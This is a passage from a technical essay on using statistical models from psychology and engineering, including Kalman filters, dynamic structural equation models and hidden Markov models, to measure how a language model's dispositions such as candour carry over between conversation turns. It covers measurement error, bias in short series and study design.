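At turn 1, the score is 2 above the prediction, and the filter raises the estimate by 61% of that difference, to 1.22. The prediction for turn 2 is 0.6 × 1.22, or 0.73, with a variance of 0.36 × 0.61 + 1, or 1.22. The 0.61 here is the variance of the turn 1 estimate, which equals the gain only because R is 1. The second score is at the usual level, but the estimate falls only to 0.33, because the previous score was high and any single score is noisy. If the second score were missing, the filter would skip the correction and keep the prediction of 0.73 and its variance of 1.22.

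The filter also measures how well a set of parameters fits the scores. It predicts a mean and a variance, P + R, for each score, and these determine the score's probability density. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these densities. For the two scores above, it is −3.61 at φ = 0.6 and −3.53 at φ = 0 with the same noise variances. Two scores are hardly enough to distinguish substantial inertia from none, but thousands of turns can be enough.

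### Many short series or one long one

DSEM and state-space modelling share their equations, but researchers tend to use them on different data. A psychologist with 50 reports from each of 100 people fits one model to everyone at once, with random effects. An engineer with one long record usually fits a model to that record alone and filters it step by step. *At the Frontiers of Modeling Intensive Longitudinal Data* calls these the top-down and bottom-up approaches. The bottom-up approach models each case separately before looking for similarities.

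Fitting conversations together helps most when each is short. Suppose the average inertia across conversations is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one 40-turn conversation gives an estimate of 0.8 when fitted alone. Even without measurement error, the standard error of 0.8 is about √((1 − 0.5²)/40), or 0.14, so most of the gap between 0.8 and 0.5 is probably due to chance. Weighting the average and this estimate by their precision gives a pooled estimate of 0.60. With 4,000 turns, the standard error would be only 0.014, and the pooled estimate would stay close to 0.8.

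A developer can fit DSEM to a set of finished conversations to estimate the population's parameters, then use a Kalman filter with those parameters to track a new agent run as it happens. The filter estimates each state using only the scores so far. Once the run is over, a related procedure, the Kalman smoother, improves these estimates by also using the later scores.

### Estimation and convergence

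DSEM software usually uses Bayesian estimation. The researcher first gives each parameter a prior distribution, which describes the values that are plausible before seeing the data. Combining the priors with the likelihood gives the posterior distribution. No formula exists for the posterior of a model like this one, so the software draws thousands of samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each sample depends on the one before. The middle 95% of the samples for a parameter form its 95% credible interval.

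A prior that is harmless in a diary study can be a poor choice for an agent. Sørensen uses a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 for the average inertia after the arctanh transformation. This puts two-thirds of the probability between φ = −0.76 and φ = 0.76, which suits moods measured hours apart. But it puts only about 0.4% above 0.99, and a slow-moving disposition could easily have an inertia that high from one tool call to the next. With little data, the prior would pull the estimate down.

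Before using the samples, researchers check whether the chains have converged. They usually start several chains from different points and compute R̂ (R-hat), which compares the spread across chains with the spread within each one. R̂ should be very close to 1. An older threshold was 1.10, and a newer one is 1.01. Because successive samples are similar, researchers also compute the effective sample size, which is the number of independent samples that would give the same precision. Sørensen cites about 400 as sensible for averages and 1,000 for reliable intervals.

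The original algorithm for DSEM is slow when it has to estimate hidden states, because it samples the state of every person at every time point as well as the parameters. The sampling plan has 40 conversations of 40 turns, so this adds 1,600 unknowns. Sørensen's method uses the Kalman filter to calculate the likelihood without sampling the states.

Sørensen tested the new method on data from 125 students who rated eight feelings six times a day for 40 days, with 28% of the ratings missing. The method converged after 22 hours, while Sørensen's own version of the older algorithm still had an R̂ of 1.36 after 87 hours and would have needed over a year to reach an effective sample size of 1,000. The average inertia was 0.63 for positive feelings and 0.80 for negative ones. Sørensen calls these rough estimates, because over a quarter of the ratings of negative feelings were exactly zero and the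 model treated nights like any other interval.

| Software | What it fits | How it handles the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Mplus (proprietary) | The full DSEM framework | Samples each one |
| ctsem (R package) | Continuous-time models with random effects | Kalman filter |
| dynr (R package) | Linear and nonlinear state-space models without random effects | Kalman filter |
| Stan | Any model the researcher can program in it | Kalman filter in Sørensen's program |

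The sampling plan is small enough that computing time hardly matters. In a simulation with three indicators, 50 people and 100 time points, Sørensen's method took about three minutes to reach an effective sample size of 1,000, and the older method took about nine. The amount of data is a more serious limit. Sørensen cites one study that requires at least 50 people with 25 time points each, and another that recommends 100 people with 100 time points each for factor models with random effects.

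Forty conversations are too few by either standard. The developer could simplify the model by letting only μ and φ vary between conversations, or collect more data. In a simulation study cited in *At the Frontiers of Modeling Intensive Longitudinal Data*, extra people made up for a lack of time points more easily than extra time points made up for a lack of people. With language models, extra conversations also take less compute than extra turns, because each later turn involves processing a longer context.

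### The COGITO study

*At the Frontiers of Modeling Intensive Longitudinal Data* gives a full example using human data from the COGITO study, which followed 101 adults aged 20 to 31 and 103 aged 65 to 80. On about 100 days, participants came to a laboratory and rated ten positive and ten negative feelings. The analysis includes dynamics and random effects, but it has no factor model because it averages each set of ten ratings.

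The first model gave each person their own average and inertia for both kinds of feeling, and their own effect of each kind on the other the next day. The previous day's feelings explained 16 to 26% of the day-to-day variance within people. If this were all due to inertia, φ would be about 0.4 to 0.5. The average standardised effects of one kind of feeling on the other were tiny, between 0.03 and 0.09.

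The second model also let the size and correlation of the innovations differ between people. This changed the estimated relationships among the averages and inertias, which the first model had already included. Assuming the same innovation variance for every conversation could therefore also lead to misleading conclusions about inertia.

The third model added depressive symptoms measured before and after the 100 days. In the younger group, people with more symptoms at the start tended to have more inertia in their negative feelings, and people with more inertia tended to have more symptoms at the end, even after controlling for initial symptoms. The correlation between positive and negative innovations also indirectly linked initial symptoms to later ones. The analysis estimated nine indirect effects in each age group, so one of these two could be a chance finding, though the result for inertia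 agrees with earlier studies.

For a language model, the system prompt could replace the initial symptoms, and failure at the task could replace the later symptoms. The analysis would then estimate how much of a prompt's effect on failure goes through inertia. As in COGITO, an association between inertia and the outcome wouldn't prove that inertia caused the outcome.

### Yes-or-no scores and short scales

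The equations so far treat scores as continuous and errors as normally distributed. That is reasonable for an average of several ratings from 0 to 100, less reasonable for a scale from 0 to 3 like ContextEcho's, and wrong for a record of whether the agent asked permission.

A common solution is to assume a continuous response behind each yes or no. The agent asks permission whenever η(t) plus a standard normal error exceeds a threshold τ. The probability of asking is then Φ(η(t) − τ), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. An ordinal scale from 0 to 3 needs three thresholds.

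On this scale, equal changes in the state can have very different effects on behaviour. Suppose two agents' caution falls by one unit each. The first goes from asking permission 80% of the time to 44%, and the second from 98% to 85%. A model that treated the yes-or-no record as continuous would estimate a much smaller change for the second agent.

Mplus can fit dynamic models with binary or ordinal outcomes, but McNeish, Somers and Savord (2024), in *Dynamic structural equation models with binary and ordinal outcomes in Mplus*, warn that these involve more than a simple extension of the continuous case. They also take longer to fit, because the Kalman filter can't remove the hidden continuous responses exactly and the software has to sample one for every score. Graded ratings of the same behaviour are therefore usually a better choice for a developer who can get them.

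### Hidden Markov models

A disposition may also switch between a few distinct modes instead of moving gradually. For example, an assistant in a long role-play might answer either in character or as itself, with little in between. A hidden Markov model describes this case. The state is one of K categories, and a table gives the probability of moving from each category to every other at the next step. As in a Kalman filter, the next state depends only on the current one.

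Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (July 2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark questions, with one continuous conversation for reasoning and another for coding. The reasoning conversation had yes-or-no questions followed by reading comprehension, and the coding conversation had data-science problems followed by short Python tasks. The researchers scored each answer as right or wrong and chose the number of states that best predicted the last 30% of answers without needless complexity.

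The chosen models had three states for Claude on reasoning and for GPT-5.2 on coding. A one-state model, which assumes answers are independent given the type of task, was enough for Claude on coding and GPT-5.2 on reasoning. Claude's three reasoning states had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The estimated transition probabilities imply that these states lasted about 45, 21 and 16 questions on average.

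The evidence for several states is weak. The three-state model made the held-out answers only 1.24 times as probable as the one-state model did for Claude on reasoning, and 1.31 times for GPT-5.2 on coding. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that ignoring dependence makes reliability estimates overconfident, because the credible interval for Claude's reasoning is wider with three states. But the interval was about as wide after they fully shuffled the answers (0.228 compared with 0.218), which removes any effect of order. Likewise, on simulated data with independent answers, the hidden Markov model's interval was more than five times as wide as that of a model that assumed independence. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from allowing three states rather than from dependence between answers.

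Even a real cluster of wrong answers may not come from the model's state. The analysis adjusts for which of the two benchmarks a question comes from but not for how hard it is, so several hard questions in a row would look like a spell in a bad state. The study also measures correctness, so it provides little evidence about dispositions such as candour.

Researchers can combine discrete states with the continuous model. The tutorial *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling* (2025) describes a DSEM in which the level and inertia depend on a hidden discrete state while the loadings stay the same. Latent Markov factor analysis, from the previous section, instead lets the loadings switch. For the role-playing assistant, the tutorial's model could estimate candour separately in and out of character, provided the judges' ratings measure candour the same way in both.

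### Turns, tokens or tool calls

An inertia of 0.8 means 0.8 per step, and an agent's steps can differ enormously in length. de Haan-Rietdijk, Voelkle and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete- vs. Continuous-Time Modeling of Unequally Spaced Experience Sampling Method Data*, examine the same problem in diary studies that prompt people at random times. If the correlation over one unit of time is φ, then over Δ units it is

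φ(Δ) = φ^Δ

Because the correlation falls along a curve as the gap lengthens, the effects of short and long gaps don't cancel out. At φ = 0.1 per 90 minutes, the correlation is 0.32 after 45 minutes and 0.03 after 135. The average of these two correlations is 0.17, compared with 0.1 at the average gap of 90 minutes.

Continuous-time models avoid the problem by estimating a rate of decay and calculating φ for each gap. The innovations also depend on the gap, because a longer step leaves more room for random change. Suppose an agent's inertia is 0.8 per 500 tokens:

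| Length of the step | Share of a deviation that remains | Share of the state's variance that is new |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.98 | 4% |
| 500 tokens | 0.80 | 36% |
| 3,000 tokens | 0.26 | 93% |

If half the steps had 50 tokens and half had 3,000, a single estimate of inertia per step would be roughly 0.62, which fits neither the short steps nor the long ones. De Haan-Rietdijk and colleagues recommend continuous-time models whenever possible, though they find little reason to worry about their own sampling design when φ is 0.4 or more. Gaps in that design stay below twice the average block, while an agent's longest steps can easily be 60 times as long as its shortest.

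Several ready-made models exist. *Hierarchical Bayesian continuous time dynamic modeling* (Driver and Voelkle, 2018) describes the method behind ctsem, which lets all parameters differ between people. *A Continuous-Time Dynamic Factor Model for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (Abbott, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) combines continuous-time dynamics with a factor model for several indicators.

A simpler alternative is a fine grid with missing values. *Characterizing the dynamics, reactivity and controllability of moods in depression* uses a one-minute grid for a Kalman filter of mood with outside inputs. *At the Frontiers of Modeling Intensive Longitudinal Data* cites simulations in which grids gave good estimates even with more than 80% of values missing. The 12 probe points in the developer's sampling plan fit on a 40-turn grid, with the other 28 turns left missing.

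The researcher still has to choose the unit of time, and nobody appears to have compared the options for language models. Clock time is a natural choice for people but a poor one for language models. A person's mood can change overnight, but if a user closes a chat and returns the next day, the model's weights and context are the same. Only changes outside the conversation, such as new files or a new model version, depend on how much time has passed.

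Turns are a sensible default unit of time for a chat, because each reply is a new chance to be candid and the developer wants to predict the next one. For a coding agent, tool calls are better, since a single user turn can contain dozens of actions. Tokens make the most sense if earlier conduct loses influence as more text separates it from the current reply. But a 50,000-token log file probably shouldn't count as much as 50,000 tokens of the agent's own writing, because the log gives the agent nothing of its own to imitate. Fitting the model separately with two of these units and comparing how well each version predicts new trajectories is safer than relying on such arguments.

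### Where language models strain the assumptions

All these models assume that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call their hidden state a sufficient summary of the recent interaction history, although both AI models had the whole conversation in context. The assumption is at least plausible for a person, because most of what happened last Tuesday affects their mood today only through how it changed them.

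Suppose an assistant is equally candid at turn 30 of two conversations, and both users bring up their novels at turn 31. One of the users wrote at turn 3, "When we get to my novel, don't spare my feelings." The model predicts the same candour in both conversations and will probably be wrong about one. No value of φ can correct this, because the instruction had no effect for 27 turns and then a large one.

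Adding lags helps if the delay is always about the same. *DTVEM-RE* (2026) notes that continuous-time models assume the effect of the past decays exponentially. It contrasts them with DTVEM, an earlier method that estimates the effect at each delay without assuming a shape and can reveal delayed effects and second peaks. But a user may return to the novel after 5 turns or 50, and averaging over conversations would blur the effect across all the delays.

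Researchers who study language models have an advantage here, because they can read the whole memory too. They can code whether an earlier instruction applies to the current message and include the answer as an input. In the example, x would be 1 at turn 31 in one conversation and 0 in the other. If the innovations still correlate from turn to turn after such inputs are added, the model is missing some of the past.

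The parameters probably aren't constant either. Wan and colleagues found that agents imitate their earlier responses more strongly in longer contexts, so inertia may rise during a run. Compaction can also remove the text that carried an earlier deviation forward. The developer can let φ vary with context length and use a separate value for the first turn after a compaction.

The innovations may not be random in the usual sense either. With random sampling off and a scripted user, the conversation would ideally be identical every time, but the estimated innovation variance would still be above zero. All of that variance would come from effects of the text that x leaves out. With sampling on, the variance includes both those effects and chance, and running the same script several times shows roughly how much is chance.

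Finally, the model should estimate the mean and variance of the starting state separately from the long-run values. The Kalman example uses the state's long-run variance, 1.56, as its starting variance, which suits a record that begins partway through a process, such as a diary study. A conversation has a first turn, when the assistant has only its system prompt and one message to respond to, and ContextEcho found large shifts within the first 25 steps of some runs. Without separate starting estimates, an assistant's normal settling-in may make the estimated inertia too high.

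## Checking what the data can identify

Software for dynamic models returns an estimate for every parameter, whether or not the data can determine it. A parameter is identified if changing its value changes the data the model predicts, even after the other parameters adjust to compensate. If two sets of values predict the same data, more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. An example is the earlier case where every judge's intercept fell in proportion to its loading, because a real fall in candour predicts the same ratings. More often in practice, the predictions differ, but by too little to detect in a forty-turn conversation.

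### Innovations and measurement error

An innovation changes the assistant's candour, while measurement error changes only the score. Both make the scores vary from turn to turn, so a model with one score per turn can tell them apart only by using the scores at later turns.

Take a single conversation with no input. The state has the variance V = Q/(1 − φ²), where Q is the variance of the innovations, and measurement error adds R. The reliability ρ of a score is V/(V + R). After k turns a share φ^k of any deviation in the state remains, and errors at different turns are unrelated, so scores k turns apart have the covariance φ^k V. Dividing by the variance of the scores gives their autocorrelation:

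r(k) = φ^k ρ

The correlation between neighbouring scores, r(1), is therefore φρ, and the correlation two turns apart, r(2), is φ²ρ. So r(2)/r(1) gives φ, and r(1)²/r(2) gives the reliability, ρ.

Suppose φ is 0.8 and the reliability is 0.5. A naive autoregressive model, with no term for measurement error, estimates φ as the correlation between neighbouring scores, which is 0.4. This estimate implies that a deviation halves in about 0.8 turns, when it actually takes 3.1. The mistake is visible at longer lags, where the naive model predicts far too little correlation.

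| Turns apart | Actual autocorrelation | Prediction of the naive fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Human data contain enough noise for this to matter. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, analysed the daily moods of eight women and attributed roughly 30 to 50% of each woman's variance to measurement error. In their simulations with 100 scores per series, the naive model's 95% intervals for φ contained the true value less than 90% of the time when error made up only 13% of the variance.

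If φ is 0, every autocorrelation is 0 whatever the reliability, and we can estimate only the sum Q + R from the scores. A total variance of 128 could then consist of 100 from real changes in candour and 28 from the judge's mistakes, or the reverse. Values of φ near 0 cause almost as much trouble. At φ = 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, the first two autocorrelations are 0.05 and 0.005. Even with 1,600 scores, each has a standard error of about 0.025, so their ratio is mostly noise.

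Adding an error term is the right response, but it often fails in short series. When Schuurman and colleagues fitted the correct model by maximum likelihood, the software often estimated one of the two variances, usually the measurement error, as exactly zero. With φ at 0.5 and error at 43% of the variance, this happened in almost 30% of series with 200 scores and almost 13% of series with 500. A rough explanation is that the autocorrelations are small: r(2) is 0.14 here and r(1)² is 0.08, so chance can push r(2) below r(1)². The implied reliability then exceeds 1, and the closest estimate the software can give is an error variance of zero. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the scores contain no noise.

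Bayesian estimation did better. Its intervals for φ generally had at least 95% coverage until error made up three-quarters of the variance, though some bias remained.

Schuurman and colleagues also tried an equivalent form called ARMA(1,1), in which the score depends on its previous value, with weight φ, and on the previous shock, with weight θ. They expected it to work better when φ is near 0, but it recovered the parameters less well. Rewriting the model can't remove the underlying problem, because with φ = 0.5 and θ = −0.5 the two terms cancel and the series is pure noise, just as it is when both are 0.

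### Many replies from one history

In these models, "measurement error" means anything that affects one score but doesn't carry over to the next. Schuurman and Hamaker (2019), in *Measurement Error and Person-Specific Reliability in Multilevel Autoregressive Modeling*, give the example of someone who eats a tasty snack while filling out an hourly mood questionnaire. The snack really improves the person's mood, but if the effect is gone an hour later, it counts as error. What counts as error also depends on how often scores are taken. If an assistant is unusually blunt for three turns, the bluntness is part of the state when every turn is scored, but noise when only every eighth turn is scored.

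Repeating the question under identical conditions would give the error variance directly. Schuurman and Hamaker recount a thought experiment in which the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld imagined asking a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, "washing his brains" and asking again, many times over. The nearest practical version is to repeat an item within the same questionnaire. Half the average squared difference between the two answers then estimates the error variance, provided the person's state hasn't changed in between (Leertouwer and Schuurman, 2023, *Reliability for single item measures*). But people may remember their first answer and repeat it for the sake of consistency. If someone guesses 45 and answers 45 again a minute later, a careless guess looks perfectly reliable.

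Forking a conversation carries out Lazarsfeld's experiment literally, because neither copy contains the other's reply. As before, any difference between the two discarded replies counts as measurement error. The invented scores below are for two replies to the same business plan at each of five turns.

| Turn | First reply | Second reply | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 88 | 80 | 8 | 84 |
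| 17 | 77 | 87 | −10 | 82 |
| 18 | 82 | 70 | 12 | 76 |
| 19 | 63 | 69 | −6 | 66 |
| 20 | 74 | 70 | 4 | 72 |

The squared differences average 72, so the error variance of a single reply, R, is half that, or 36. The five averages have a variance of 54. Averaging two replies halves the error variance to 18, so the state variance is 54 − 18 = 36. A single reply therefore has a reliability of 36/(36 + 36) = 0.5. If a naive fit to single probe replies gave an inertia of 0.4, dividing by this reliability would correct it to 0.8.

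Five neighbouring turns are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to estimate V, because neighbouring states resemble each other. The developer's sampling plan has 1,920 pairs of replies, which would be enough to estimate an average R with a standard error of about 3% of its value. Using pairs also works when φ is 0, because it doesn't need anything to carry over between turns.

Turning off random sampling would spoil this check, because both replies should then be identical and R would appear to be zero, even though a slight rewording of the probe might change the score. A second judge can't replace a second reply. Two judges who read the same unusually blunt reply will agree that it is blunt, but their agreement doesn't show how the assistant would have answered on another draw.

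Forks can also separate real but short-lived changes, such as the snack's effect on mood, from noise. Suppose single probe scores have a variance of 100 and autocorrelations of 0.40 and 0.32. The autocorrelations imply that φ is 0.8 and that the lasting state accounts for 50 of the 100. If pairs of replies give an error variance of 30, the remaining 20 comes from changes that affect every reply at a given turn but are gone by the next, as might happen when the user has just made a joke. A diary study would have to count all the variance outside the lasting state as error.

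Chance variation in an ordinary reply can act as an innovation instead. To measure it, the developer can draw 100 replies to the same message at turn 10, keep each in its own copy of the conversation, and collect eight discarded probe replies from each copy. If the turn 10 reply had no effect on later behaviour, the copies' averages would differ only through probe noise, with a variance of 36/8 = 4.5. If the variance is 12, the remaining 7.5 is innovation from sampling a single reply. The estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 and takes 900 calls to the model under test. It covers only innovations from sampling, so Q will be larger if users' messages also have effects that the recorded input x leaves out.

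### Short series

When a series is short, subtracting each conversation's own average makes the estimate of inertia too low, even if the scores are perfectly measured. Deviations from an average must sum to zero, so one high score makes the other deviations lower. With eight independent scores, any two deviations have a correlation of −1/7.

Nickell (1981), in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*, worked out the size of the resulting bias. It is approximately

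−(1 + φ)/(T − 1)

At φ = 0.5 and T = 8, this gives a bias of about −0.21, so an inertia of 0.5 appears as 0.29. The exact formula, given in the lecture notes *Topics in Panel Data Econometrics* (2015), puts the bias at −0.205. It assumes that there are many units with the same φ, that each has its own average, that T is fixed, and that the process had settled into its usual pattern before the first score. An assistant that is still settling in during its first few turns violates the last assumption, and the formula is then only a rough guide. T counts the steps between scores, so a conversation with only eight scores has T = 7 and a bias of about −0.235.

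Running more conversations doesn't reduce the bias. In simulations by Hamaker and Grasman with an average φ of 0.3, the bias was about −0.07 with 20 scores per person, −0.03 with 50 and −0.01 with 100, regardless of the number of people. Adding people only narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, so with 20 scores each, the 95% interval contained the true average 76% of the time for 20 people, 48% for 50 and 20% for 100.

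DSEM largely avoids this bias by estimating each conversation's usual level together with its inertia. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (Klosin, 2024) reviews other corrections that economists have developed. Instrumental-variable methods use earlier scores to predict recent changes, but the estimates can depend heavily on which earlier scores the researcher chooses. Analytic methods calculate the bias and subtract it. The jackknife compares estimates from series of different lengths. Halving a series roughly doubles the bias, so if 40 turns give an inertia of 0.46 and the two halves average 0.42, the full series underestimates inertia by about 0.04, and the corrected estimate is 0.46 + 0.04 = 0.50. The jackknife is easy to apply but gives larger standard errors than the analytic methods.

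With a single agent run, there are no other conversations to pool data from. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) finds that the usual estimators are severely biased in short series. Its correction simulates many series with known values of φ, records the estimate from each, and uses that relationship to work back from an observed estimate to φ.

Leaving the previous state out of the model can cause bias even for a developer who cares only about reactivity. Klosin shows that the estimated effect of an input can be biased this way even if the inputs are random, and in all of Klosin's simulations this bias was larger than Nickell's. In data on temperature and national income, including past income lowered the estimated effect of a hotter year on growth by 10%. It lowered the estimated effect on the level of income by 120%, which reversed its sign.

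The reason is again that the average is subtracted. A hostile message at turn 3 also lowers candour at turns 4 and 5, which lowers the average that turn 3 is compared with. With ten turns, φ = 0.8 and hostility assigned at random, a regression without the previous state would recover only about 75% of the true reactivity, so a β of −4 would appear as −3. With 40 turns, it would recover 91%.

Short series also complicate the correction for noise. With φ = 0.8, a reliability of 0.5 and 40 turns, subtracting each conversation's average lowers both autocorrelations, and their ratio is about 0.7 instead of 0.8. The ratio helps explain where the information comes from, but the estimate should come from a model that accounts for the usual level and the noise together.

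### How many turns and conversations

The usual level is hard to estimate when inertia is high, because the scores stay above or below it for long stretches. Suppose candour has a variance of 64 and the judge makes no mistakes. The average of 40 independent turns would have a standard error of 1.3 points. At φ = 0.8, the standard error for 40 turns is about 3.6 points, the same as for five independent turns.

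Estimating a separate inertia for every conversation takes far more data than estimating one for all of them. Holtmann and Koslowski (2025), in *Modeling within-level latent interaction effects in multilevel vector-autoregressive models*, simulated two variables, each with its own inertia, where the first also affects the second over time. When everyone had the same dynamics and scores were measured perfectly, 100 people with 50 time points each were enough to recover all the parameters accurately. When the dynamics varied between people, none of the fits with 50 time points met their strict convergence criteria with 100 people, and only 4% did with 200.

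Adding a factor model with three indicators per variable raised the requirements again. These are the shares of simulated data sets in which that model converged:

| Time points per person | 100 people | 150 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 51% |
| 150 | 87% | 99% |
| 200 | 98% | 100% |

The developer's model is simpler than this one, since it has a single state and no interaction between variables, but the developer has only 40 conversations of 40 turns to fit it. Leaving out the factor model would be a poor way to reduce the amount of data needed. Holtmann and Koslowski found that ignoring measurement error biased estimates of the dynamics by more than 10% at reliabilities of 0.72 and 0.5.

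The sensible simplification is to give each conversation its own usual level but use the same inertia for all of them. *The interdependence of substance use, satisfaction with life, and psychological distress* did this with 164 people and 11 occasions, which were too few to estimate an inertia for each person. Another compromise is to sort the conversations into a few types, but this also needs long series. *Modeling qualitative between-person heterogeneity in time series using latent class vector autoregressive models* reports acceptable results with 50 people and 50 time points each, and warns that the method works only if each person has enough time points to identify their type.

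### False differences in inertia

A multilevel model allows for chance differences between the conversations' estimated inertias, but it doesn't automatically allow for differences in noise.

A judge may also find some conversations harder to rate than others, just as the judge in the earlier example found late replies harder to rate. If candour is harder to rate in conversations about poetry than in those about tax law, a naive fit will estimate lower inertia for the poetry conversations, and the developer might conclude that the assistant recovers faster when it talks about poetry.

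A change in the state's variability can have the same effect. If a new system prompt cuts the variance of the assistant's candour from 64 to 16, while R stays at 64 and φ at 0.8, the reliability falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the naive inertia from 0.4 to 0.16. The prompt appears to have removed most of the inertia, although it changed only the size of the innovations.

Schuurman and Hamaker therefore let both the error variance and the innovation variance differ from person to person. These variances are hard to estimate from a short series with one score per turn. The developer's plan has 48 pairs of probe replies in every conversation, enough to estimate each conversation's error variance for probes with a standard error of about 20%. To estimate the error variance for ordinary replies, the developer needs repeated ratings of the same reply, preferably by several judges.

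More replies can't cure every false appearance of inertia, since a user who stays hostile for ten turns also produces ten similar scores.

### Scale, rotation and labels

Fixing the first judge's loading at 1 gave candour a unit and a direction. Without that constraint, reversing the sign of every loading and every value of candour would leave the predicted scores unchanged but turn candour into evasiveness. Reactivity, unlike inertia, depends on the unit. A β of −4 on one judge's scale becomes −8 on a scale twice as wide, so values of β from two studies are comparable only if both use the same anchor.

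A model with two latent states has a further problem, because a researcher can rotate the axes that define them. Suppose candour has an inertia of 0.8 and warmth an inertia of 0.2, with independent innovations of equal size and no effect of one on the other. Define two new states as the sum of candour and warmth and the difference between them, each divided by √2. Both new states have an inertia of 0.5, and a one-unit increase in either raises the other by 0.3 at the next turn. If the loadings are adjusted to match, both versions predict the same scores.

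The developer might therefore report that two dispositions reinforce each other, while another analyst fits the same data equally well and finds no influence between them. Assuming that there are no cross-effects would remove the ambiguity, but whether there are any is what the developer is trying to find out. A better solution is to include at least one indicator for each state that doesn't load on the other. The indicator for candour could be whether the reply names the planted flaw, and the one for warmth could be a count of friendly greetings, if the developer has reason to believe that candour doesn't affect that count.

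Hidden Markov models have the same problem with names. A model with three states fits equally well under any of the six ways to number them. If the chains of a Bayesian sampler number the states differently, averaging each state's estimates across chains is meaningless. For example, success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, like those estimated for Claude's reasoning, could all average to 59%. Ordering the states by success rate prevents this, as long as the rates are clearly different.

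Establishing whether separate modes exist is harder than fixing their numbering. Suppose an assistant has two modes, with candour at 84 in one and 68 in the other, and a 10% chance of switching at each turn. The correlation between its states k turns apart is 0.8^k, the same as for a disposition that changes gradually with an inertia of 0.8. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two from autocorrelations, but they can from the distribution of scores if measurement error is small enough. With an error standard deviation of 8, single scores from the two modes form one broad peak. Averaging eight probe replies at each point reduces the error to about 2.8, and two separate peaks appear.

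For each quantity the developer wants to estimate, a different kind of data removes the ambiguity:

| Parameter | Threat | Data that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual level, μ | High inertia makes 40 turns worth only a few independent ones | Longer conversations, or more of them if only the average level matters |
| Innovation variance, Q, and error variance, R | Inseparable at φ = 0 with one score per turn | Two or more discarded replies from the same history; repeated ratings of ordinary replies |
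| Average inertia, φ | Noise pulls it towards 0 | The same repeated replies and ratings, or several indicators with independent errors |
| Average inertia, φ | Subtracting averages biases it downwards in short series | More turns per conversation, or a model that estimates μ jointly |
| Differences in inertia between conversations | Differences in noise or in the size of innovations | Repeated replies within every conversation, and well over 100 turns in each |
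| Reactivity, β | Leaving out the previous state; no fixed unit | Consecutive scores with recorded inputs, and the same anchor indicator in every study |
| Effects of one disposition on another | Rotation of the latent states | An indicator for each disposition that doesn't reflect the other |
| Separate modes | A gradual state has the same autocorrelations | Averages of several replies at each point, precise enough to show separate peaks |

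## Separating carryover from reactions to the current input

Suppose an assistant refuses 90% of requests about explosives and 10% of requests about garden chemicals, and each reply depends only on the current request. A user asks about explosives for fifty turns and then about garden chemicals for fifty more. Over the whole conversation, the assistant refuses 82% of the time right after a refusal and 18% of the time right after an answer. The difference, 0.64, is the correlation between one turn and the next. This correlation comes entirely from the order of the requests, though it could be mistaken for strong inertia. Shuffling the requests would bring it down to zero.

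The same thing happens with graded scores. If inertia is zero, successive states correlate at L × r, where L is the share of variance in the state that the input explains and r is the correlation between successive inputs. With L at 0.65 and r at 0.55, the correlation between states is about 0.36, an ordinary value for human moods.

### The same events for everyone

Psychologists faced this problem first. Koval and colleagues cite evidence that more intense negative events partly explain the inertia of negative emotions in daily life. In their own two film-clip studies, inertia averaged 0.40 and 0.33 for negative feelings, and 0.31 and 0.25 for positive ones.

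Since everyone saw the same films in the same order, differences in inertia between participants can't come from different events. Koval and colleagues conclude that the link between inertia and depressive symptoms must come from how people respond, for example from impaired recovery. The design supports the general conclusion better than it supports impaired recovery, because reacting more strongly to the films can also raise inertia. Suppose the emotional effects of successive films correlate at 0.4 and nobody's feelings carry over from one film to the next. A participant would show an inertia of 0.08 if the films explained 20% of the variance in their feelings, and 0.32 if the films explained 80%. The researchers also standardised each person's ratings, but this leaves those shares unchanged. The average inertia of 0.40 also includes any contribution from the order of the films.

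A developer can get more out of this design, because the same assistant can go through the same inputs many times. Suppose a developer runs one script of forty user messages forty times with random sampling on. The average score across runs at each turn includes all the script's effects, including any lasting effects of earlier messages. Once the developer subtracts this average, the remaining differences between runs come only from sampled replies, their consequences and measurement error. If a run that is truly 10 points above average at turn 12 tends to be 4 points above at turn 13, that is carryover, since every run received the same messages. The runs also start out identical, so the developer doesn't need to subtract each run's own average, and the short-series bias doesn't arise.

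The script has to make sense whatever the assistant replies, which rules out most natural conversations. It also measures carryover only within the range of replies the assistant happens to produce.

### Messages that predict the level but not the change

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with users who did respond. In each of three open-weight models, they first found a direction in the activations that separates the default assistant character from roles such as a bard or a ghost. They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

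To find out why, Lu and colleagues embedded 15,000 user messages and used the embeddings to predict the model's position on this axis in its next reply. The embeddings explained 53 to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had changed since the previous reply. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position, though they note that the message itself depends on the conversation.

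The two percentages fit that conclusion. Let L be the share of variance in position that the current message explains, r the correlation between successive messages in the respect that matters for position, and a the correlation between successive positions. The message then explains this share of the variance in the change:

L(1 − r)² / (2(1 − a))

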